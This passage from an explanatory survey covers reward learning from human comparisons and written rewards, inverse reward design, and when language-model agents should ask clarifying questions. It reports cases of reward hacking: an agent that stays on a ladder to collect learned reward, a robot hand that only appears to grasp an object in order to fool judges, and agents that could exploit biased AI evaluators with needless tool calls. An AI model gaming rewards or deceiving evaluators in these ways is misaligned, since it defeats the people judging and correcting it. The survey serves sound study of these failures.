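where the value of a state is the best return the agent can still get from there, and later amounts are discounted. The kitchen is worth 8.1, the hall 10 and the bedroom 6.56. Two moves of delay multiply the last value by 0.81, so the regret is 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 for the first clip and 8.1 − 5.31 = 2.79 for the second. The choice formula stays the same, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward, and predicts that people choose the first clip 94% of the time.

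When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares each action's expected return with that of the best action, regardless of the actual outcome. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas the summed-reward model favours a winning purchase because it counts the reward received.

### What the choices can reveal

The two models also differ in how much a program could learn from unlimited comparisons. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble either wins 11 points or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, whereas with a prize of 9 it would lose half a point. A person who always picks the clip with the higher sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the program can't learn from their choices whether the agent should gamble. A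 person who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers safety when the prize is 9.

Adding the same number to every step's reward can also change the agent's best behaviour without changing the predicted choices between equally long clips. Suppose the agent loses a point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to each step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, but the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason, which also avoided this problem. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

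### How fifty people chose

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

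The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). The gap is modest, equivalent to assigning the person's actual choice a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively. But when two pairs of clips differed equally in summed reward, people's choices still depended on where the clips began and ended, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

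Better prediction also helped the agent when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than random driving.

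The regret model makes its own demanding assumption, that people can recognise the best course of action. The van game tested this to some extent, because the best route was hard to find even though bad moves were easy to spot. The participants also knew exactly what every event was worth, unlike someone judging a backflip.

### An agent that stays on the ladder

If people reward progress and the program assumes they are comparing total reward, it starts to treat a step towards the goal as a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 point per step in the stage just before it, and waits 100 steps on average after each success before it can try again. The best policy earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward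 gives 5 points per step for the stage before the goal, the agent expects 5 points per step for staying there and only about 1 for going on to the goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

They trace the problem to people judging a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and people choose by the value of the state each step leads to, the learned reward equals that value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

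A follow-up to the backflip work had a similar problem. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations, and their method beat plain imitation in seven of nine games. But in Montezuma's Revenge, as Marklund and colleagues recount, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and it stopped at the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was higher when it got close to the key.

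This is reward hacking, even though the reward was inferred from comparisons rather than written by hand. The agent can also learn behaviour that only looks correct to the person judging it. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

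### Teaching people to compare as the model assumes

If people's comparisons don't match the formula, researchers can change the formula or try to change how people compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people compare without changing what they want. In the delivery game, they steered some participants towards comparing by summed reward and others towards comparing by regret.

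| What the researchers changed | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's summed reward or regret | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Trained people to calculate it | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Trained them in one game, then asked about another | Clear shift | No shift |
| Only reworded the question | Small shift | No significant shift |

The first method requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. The last takes almost no effort. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Contractors following that instruction would ignore where the robot is heading, as the summed-reward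 model assumes people do.

Training people to calculate regret probably failed to carry over to a new game because it tired them. They reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to add up rewards. They also had less room to move closer to the regret model, since untrained participants already fitted it better than trained participants fitted the summed-reward model.

In seven of the eight combinations in the table, the program learned better reward functions from the influenced choices. The exception was training towards summed reward within one game, where results got worse. The paper's conclusion omits this exception and attributes an improvement to all the training. Apart from the first method, each group had only nine or ten people. Wording can also have unplanned effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider where the van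 ended up moved their choices significantly towards regret instead.

### Other ways to read a choice

Most methods still follow the 2017 approach closely, as Muslimani and colleagues noted in January 2026. The alternatives change what the program assumes, what it asks for or what it does with the answer:

- *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people add the rewards in a clip to what they believe will follow. It shows that a program can still recover their goals, even if those beliefs are wrong.
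- *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people understand how the current agent would carry on after the clip, which is less demanding than knowing the best possible continuation.
- Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, train the agent on judgements of whole clips, because rewards for single steps are unreliable when people have only compared clips. Their method beat earlier ones on simulated robots.
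- *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to give a reason with each choice, and the reward model learns to predict both.
- *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret model to language models, on the view that people judge an answer against a better one they can imagine.

Comparing whole runs avoids part of the problem. If two runs start in the same state and continue to the end, and nothing in them is random, the regret and summed-reward models predict the same choices, because nothing happens after the runs end. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole trajectories for this kind of reason in their method for repairing a faulty reward function. But longer clips take more time to watch, and Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip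 but less per frame from them than from shorter ones.

### Comparing agents that work for many steps

Comparing behaviour takes much longer for language-model agents, whose runs can include dozens of messages and tool calls. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewing errors that an AI judge had flagged needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service run and 30 minutes for each data-analysis run. If every comparison required two 20-minute reviews, the 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip would take 600 hours. People could compare runs more quickly than this, but they would miss more.

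One response is to ask people a narrower question. *PADMÉ* (2026) has people compare two agent conversations on a single named criterion and ignore everything else, so a conversation that fails the task can be preferred. This makes each answer easier to interpret, but somebody has to choose the criteria and decide how to combine them, just as the author of a reward function does.

Comparisons can also be produced automatically. The dataset behind *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Some of the pairs were made by rewinding videos, so that progress appears to reverse, or by matching a video with the wrong task. Nobody has to judge these pairs, but they can only convey distinctions that someone thought of in advance.

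Developers can also have an AI model make the comparisons. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which agents used tools. A panel of language models had labelled the pairs, and two people who checked a sample agreed well with each other. The evaluators included GPT-5 and other models available in early 2026. The best of them chose the better trajectory 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the longest inputs, several did worse than guessing.

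The weak evaluators' mistakes followed patterns that an agent could learn to exploit. When a user changed a request halfway through, they often favoured the agent that had completed the original plan. They also often preferred an agent that called tools unnecessarily to one that answered directly. An agent trained on such judgements could raise its reward by making useless tool calls.

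## Unseen lava: a written reward treated as evidence of what was meant

An agent can infer the intended reward function from one that somebody has already written, as well as from demonstrations and comparisons. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) do this in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass, and she tests it on a map with only those two kinds of ground. The robot is then used in a place with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her reward function gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive into the lava.

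Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the true reward, the one she had in mind. The robot assumes that her numbers produce good behaviour on the map she tested but may be wrong anywhere else.

### From one written reward to many possible ones

The inference has four steps:

1. Work out how a robot that follows the written reward would behave on Alice's test map.
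2. Take a candidate for the true reward and calculate what this behaviour would be worth under it.
3. Do the same for the behaviour that every other reward function Alice could have written would have produced on that map.
4. Make the candidate more probable if Alice's choice compares well with the alternatives, and less probable if it compares badly.

In symbols, the probability of a candidate w after the robot has seen the written reward is

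P(w | written reward, test map) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior, its probability beforehand. V(w) is the value from step 2, and β measures how reliably Alice picks a good reward function. This is the same noisily rational model, applied to writing a reward.

The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β × value) over all the reward functions Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave 1,000 points to every trajectory would look extremely probable, because Alice's robot scores well under it. But every other robot would score just as well, so her choice is no evidence for that candidate, and dividing by Z(w) cancels the advantage.

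Computing Z(w) is hard because the sum has many terms and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one. Four terrains with ten possible values each give 10,000 possible written rewards, and 20 features give 10²⁰. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a random sample of written rewards. The second sums over trajectories instead, which amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour from step 1 and then running inverse reinforcement learning.

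### Two hypotheses about lava

Suppose Alice's test map has a dirt route and a shortcut across grass, and she could have written only two reward functions, one that produces the dirt route and one that produces the shortcut. She wrote the first. With β = 1, the invented values below give the chance that she would have made this choice under each of four candidates.

| Candidate for the true reward | Value of dirt route | Value of grass shortcut | Chance that Alice writes what she wrote |
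|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad, lava is harmless | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| Grass is bad, lava costs 100 | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| Grass is fine, lava is harmless | 8 | 9 | 27% |
| Grass is fine, lava costs 100 | 8 | 9 | 27% |

If the robot first thought grass was equally likely to be bad or fine, it now puts the probability of "bad" at 77%. If it first put the probability that lava is bad at 2%, that stays at 2%, because neither route touches lava and so both hypotheses about lava predict Alice's choice equally well.

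The same would be true if Alice had written a number for lava. That number would have had no effect on her test map, so the robot would disregard it. This is sensible if she left it at zero without thinking, but the robot would also disregard a bonus she had carefully chosen for a charging station that wasn't on the map.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Suppose the direct route on the new map crosses lava. The route is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −92 if lava carries a penalty of 100, while a detour is worth 5 either way. The direct route's expected value is 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 92 = 6, which is more than 5, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average of the possible reward functions, which ignores how uncertain the robot is.

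They instead draw a sample of candidates, score each trajectory by its lowest reward under any of them, and choose the trajectory with the highest score. The lowest reward is −92 for the direct route and 5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. This works only if the sample includes a candidate that heavily penalizes lava. If each draw has a 2% chance of producing one, 64% of samples of 50 candidates and 98% of samples of 200 will include at least one.

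If the lava is harmless, caution lowers the robot's score by 3 points on this map. If harmless lava surrounds the target, the cautious robot never reaches it. Unfamiliar things can also be good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold.

Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for all candidates. Subtracting 200 from every trajectory under "lava is harmless" leaves that candidate's preferences unchanged, but the direct route now scores −192 and the detour −195. Those become the worst cases for the two routes, so the robot crosses the lava. Of the three ways the researchers tried to fix the zero, the best was to give the average behaviour on the test map a value of zero under every candidate, so that the robot falls back on behaving as it would have there. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step,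 because a sampled candidate is then useful even if it is right about only one kind of terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled candidates.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. Alice designs her reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They ran four versions of the test and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

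| Version | What the robot senses | Why a literal robot may enter lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate signal for each terrain, including lava | The written value for lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree on the first map | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw readings | 50 numbers per cell, none of which is a signal for lava | A reward fitted to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
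| Classifier | A program's label for each cell: dirt, grass or target | The program may label a lava cell as the target |

The robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two versions, and did about as well with raw readings. It can avoid lava without a lava signal because many ways of weighting the 50 numbers match on dirt, grass and target but differ on lava, and worst-case planning keeps the robot away from cells where they differ. The classifier version was much harder for every method, since a program that has already labelled lava as the target hides this difference.

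The researchers chose the written rewards in these experiments themselves instead of having designers write them. They picked the reward at random in the first two versions, and in the other two they set it to 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but many of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same mistake. If a robot were given the reward function that kept the agent at the water, and assumed the function worked as intended, it would tend to conclude that its designer did not want it to eat.

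### A separate reward for each environment

Designers who adjust a reward function to work in one environment often break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a different reward for each environment. The program treats each one as independent evidence about the same true reward, so it multiplies their probabilities together.

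In one study, 30 people used sliders to set a separate reward for a robot in each of five grid worlds. In another, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone also tried to find a single reward for all the environments. On average, separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also found separate rewards much easier to set. In the grid worlds, they gave them an average ease rating of 5.5, against 2.4 for the single reward.

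Applying the same inference to the single rewards lowered regret, but separate rewards still did better, so the inference accounts for only part of the gain. Their advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all five terrains, because each small problem was then as complicated as the whole. The participants also had an easier job than real designers because they saw the desired trajectory and only had to reproduce it.

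### Questions that reveal what the designer left out

Splitting up the work doesn't help with something that is missing from every environment, or that never affects the best choice. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and the next time it buys one. Her reward function shows which flight she wanted but not how she ranks the others.

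Their method therefore offers her a few reward functions and asks which is best. In the example there are two, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the non-stop one, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. Her answers to such questions can give far more information than a single written reward. Choosing the best of ten reward functions has ten possible outcomes, while comparing all ten in pairs can distinguish 3,628,800 orderings.

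In simulations, asking as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the program chose the sets at random. Choosing the most informative questions improved behaviour further. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no such question can reveal the value of lava if the test environment has none, since all the answers would produce the same behaviour there.

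The program can instead change the environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have it search a large set of simulated roads for the one where a new reward from the designer would be most informative. The designer then revises the reward for that road. The task was to merge a self-driving car into the left lane. The chosen roads often looked easy, but on one with only two other cars, the current reward led to a crash.

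Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried the method. The rewards they designed with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed on random roads or on the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful roads produced only a near miss between cars, with no violation. But the program can propose only what the simulator contains, so the designer will never see lava if nobody thought of it when building the simulator.

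### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers written rewards, demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback. In each case, a person picks one option from a set, and each option stands for some robot behaviour.

| Feedback | The options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
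| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Written reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in the test environment |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | All trajectories that fit the words |
| State of a room | Every state people could have left it in | The past actions that lead to that state |

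The chance that the person picks an option is then

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Suppose a person can switch the robot off, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, they would switch it off 95% of the time if carrying on were worth −3, but only 5% of the time if it were worth 3. Seeing them do so once therefore multiplies the odds of −3 over 3 by about 20.

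A robot can also interpret an instruction by considering what the person could have said instead. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The state of a room can also be evidence of preferences that a written reward leaves out. If a carpet lies between two doors and nobody has ever stepped on it, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose. Alice's robot could similarly infer from worn paths around the lava that people avoid it.

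Because the same formula applies to each kind of feedback, a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, and it can choose which kind to request. In simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were more informative at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

### When the robot is wrong about the options

In a comparison, the person chooses between two options that the robot showed them. For most other feedback, the robot has to infer what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a mistake here can make the inferred reward less accurate. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that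 they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They measured the effect in four grid worlds with lava, where simulated people demonstrated routes and the robot was wrong about which routes were available to them. The median regret was zero for each type of error, so the robot often behaved as well as it would have with the correct set of routes. The worst type had a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, in worlds where reaching the goal was worth 2. In this type, the person cannot show the best route and has some options the robot does not know about. For example, a person who has only two bad routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot believes that shorter routes with less lava were available, it infers that the person likes both lava and long walks, when the person dislikes both.

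Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes this worst type less likely. But in their peanut example, the robot goes wrong by assuming an option the shopper never considered, so the advice has limits.

Alice's forgotten lava happens to be harmless. She never considered a reward with a lava penalty, but adding such rewards to the set changes nothing, because they produce the same behaviour on her map as the ones she did consider. An omission that affects behaviour on the test map is more dangerous. Suppose the map contains a vase, and Alice's software has no setting for distance from vases. Her robot brushes past the vase, and if it assumes she could have penalised this, it infers that she doesn't mind.

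### A specifier who has no time to write everything down

In the two-hypothesis example, the robot's belief about lava was its prior, which somebody has to supply. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer one account of where such uncertainty comes from. They assume that Alice could write down her preferences completely if she had enough time. Until she does, she does not know which reward function would express them. They call this specification uncertainty and represent it with a probability distribution over reward functions. It differs from empirical uncertainty, which concerns facts about the world, such as whether there is any lava.

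The assumption is strong, since a task like "always move in the same direction" may have no suitable reward function. The distribution here also represents the designer's uncertainty rather than the robot's. If Alice builds a prior into her robot, that prior is part of the design and may itself be bad, so she cannot also use it to judge the design.

Their standard uses two reference points. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a trajectory that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe. In the building game Minecraft, for instance, a world of randomly chosen blocks would contain none of the city that a player had spent months building. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η,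 a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one of the grid worlds, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent whose performance is 3.9 or less has therefore undone at least half of what people had achieved or could expect without the agent.

Most of the studies above measured regret, by which a robot that stops in front of harmless lava can look as bad as one that does damage on the way to its target. Comparing each robot's result with the baseline value distinguishes the two, because a robot that stops leaves things roughly as they would have been without it.

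## A research question with details missing: written requests to language-model agents

A deep research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. People set its task by typing a question and, like Alice with her reward function, they leave out important details. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied which details people omit and how this affects the reports.

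### What people leave out

Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spent two weeks asking an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and started again until they were satisfied. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 such questions. In 176, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked exact terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria or a format.

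The sample excludes questions that worked the first time, so it doesn't show how often people leave out something important. Users may also have thought of some details only after reading the first report, in which case no clarifying question at the start could have drawn them out.

### The same question with and without its details

To measure the effect, the team took questions from the ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench benchmarks. A language model rewrote each complete question by removing the scope, the exact terms, the preferences or all three. For example, a question about the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* became a question about "a fungus". Two of the researchers checked the 1,922 rewrites and corrected some.

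DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 answered both versions. The first two are small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 used DR Tulu's search tools. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it met the needs stated in the complete question. The last three columns below show how the agents reacted when all the details were missing.

| Agent | Benchmark | Score, complete question | Score, details removed | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
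|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
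| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Removing one kind of detail did less damage. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu averaged 0.69 without preferences, 0.62 without scope and 0.57 without exact terms.

An agent can search well and still get a low score, since nobody could work out which fungus the user had in mind. One complete question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the operation was removed from the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though the second report could be sound for a different reader.

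The share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for stayed at about 50% for DR Tulu and went from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4, not a significant change. Tongyi's reports contain no explicit citations. Checking the sources will therefore not show a user that the report answers the wrong question.

The agents rarely asked about missing details, perhaps partly because asking meant not writing the report. The public version of DR Tulu cannot receive an answer to a question it asks. When agents stated an assumption, their scores usually fell further than when they didn't notice that a detail was missing, probably because the details they notice are the hardest to fill in. Readers can at least see from a stated assumption which question the report answers.

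### What the search records show

Wen and colleagues traced each word in the agents' searches to the first place it appeared: the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. When the question lacked details, fewer words came from the question, and more came from none of these places. The researchers attribute the untraced words to what the model learned in training.

Some of this shift is automatic, because a shorter question contains fewer words to reuse. The agents could have taken more new terms from the documents they found, but they didn't. They switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They also retrieved more new documents, yet when all the details were missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi used fewer terms from those documents in later searches. This pattern is consistent with agents filling gaps with their own expectations, although word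 counts can't prove it.

### Comparing a question with a guess

Asking is not always better than guessing, because questions take up the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, treat the choice as a comparison:

net value of a question = expected value after the answer − value of the best guess now − cost of asking

Suppose a user asks about tranexamic acid without mentioning an operation. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the user means tonsil surgery and a 40% chance that they mean bleeding in the lungs. A report on the right topic is worth 8 and one on the wrong topic 4. If the agent assumes tonsil surgery, the report's expected value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. If it asks the user which topic they mean, the answer raises that value to 8, a gain of 1.6. The agent should ask if the inconvenience to the user counts as a loss of 1.

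If the agent were 90% sure, guessing would be worth 7.6 and an answer would add only 0.4, so it should guess. But if a wrong report could lead to a dangerous treatment and was worth −20, guessing would be worth 5.2 at the same confidence, and the agent should ask. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" therefore works badly across tasks. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the comparison matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

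Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that the user may be able to correct a wrong guess. In the 60% case, suppose a correction always leads to the right report but subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome. Guessing first is then worth 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 7.2, compared with 7 for asking first. If the user has to read a long report before noticing the mistake, and the correction subtracts 5, guessing first is worth 6. On simulated household tasks, their method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked less often the longer they were allowed to reason.

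Both methods rely on a language model to list what the user might mean and estimate how likely each meaning is. If the list leaves out tonsil surgery, the agent has no reason to ask about it, just as Alice saw no reason to penalise lava. Most of the deep research agents' failures were of this kind, and no formula for weighing costs can fix them.

Agents also seem to give too little weight to the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. It reports that agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and that signs of how much damage an action could do had little effect on the agents.

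### Looking for the answer before asking

An agent can find some missing details without asking anyone. In an example from *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already holds three other items. Unless the agent checks the cart and removes them first, it will buy those too.

The researchers examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. In 11 runs the agent had never gathered the information it needed, and in another 10 it had the information but ignored it. They therefore added a second agent that steps in before any action that changes something. It reviews what the first agent has seen, looks up missing facts, and blocks the action if it conflicts with the facts. With GPT-5-mini, the share of completed tasks on the harder test set rose from 42.0% to 62.6%.

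An agent that looks things up also spares the user's attention, which matters when one person supervises several tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this case, in which the person can help with other tasks while an agent searches, and an agent that has asked a question can do other work while it waits.

### When more questions stop helping

In software tasks, researchers can measure how much asking a question helps, because automatic tests show whether the finished code works. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and let a model ask a simulated user questions before a coding agent started work.

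| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained for this | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs out of 250, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Across the models, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that the user could answer fell. Someone who reports a bug can paste an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which internal components run. When the researchers trained CLARITI without a reward for answerable questions, it asked 2.5 questions on average and the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions.

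When an agent receives a missing detail also affects whether it succeeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from agents and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one benchmark, agents solved 40% of tasks without the missing goal and 80% with it from the start. Supplying the goal after a tenth of the run gave 78%, but after three tenths it gave only 50%. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, until about halfway through the run. Supplying it at 90% of the run reduced the share of tasks solved to 25%, compared with 33% without it. When agents could decide for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average around the middle of the run, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

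Newer models do well when they have to ask questions before starting work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Nine models questioned a simulated client and then had to build the software without further help. A separate copy of each model, given the same conversation, answered questions about what the client wanted. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on those questions, but its software passed every test in only 67 of the 100 tasks. Models that understood the client better also built better software (a correlation of 0.89), though with nine models this may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

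### Training a model to ask useful questions

In tool use, too, more questions can be useless. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small questioning model to agents that handle shop and airline requests. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task, and success went from 15.4% to 14.9%. They then rewarded it for each answer that made the user's true goal more probable:

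reward = log P(goal | conversation with the answer) − log P(goal | conversation before the question)

The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, and success rose to 17.8%. When a language model judged the quality of the questions instead, success fell to 13.2%, so questions that look good are not necessarily useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that information gain also has a weakness, since it ignores whether the information will change the result.

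A model also has to learn when not to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) told a model answering questions about financial tables that it could ask for clarification. It did so for 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. They then trained it with one reward for informative answers and another for asking only when the question was ambiguous. After training, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

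When training isn't possible, changing the prompt can help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step: how sure it is of its next action, and how incomplete the request seems. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish a hard choice between clear options, which requires care, from a vague request, which the agent should ask about. On household tasks, half of them underspecified, using two numbers instead of a single score improved a combined measure of missed and needless questions by 73%.

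### Agents that carry on without a task

An agent can complete a task without paying much attention to the instruction. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots, explaining that success measures the whole system and can also come from better vision or more training data.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask a question when the task description is missing. They paused agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history and the available actions the same, and told the agents in the prompt that they could ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the laboratory and 95% in the shop. The other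 four models acted more often than they asked in nearly every setting.

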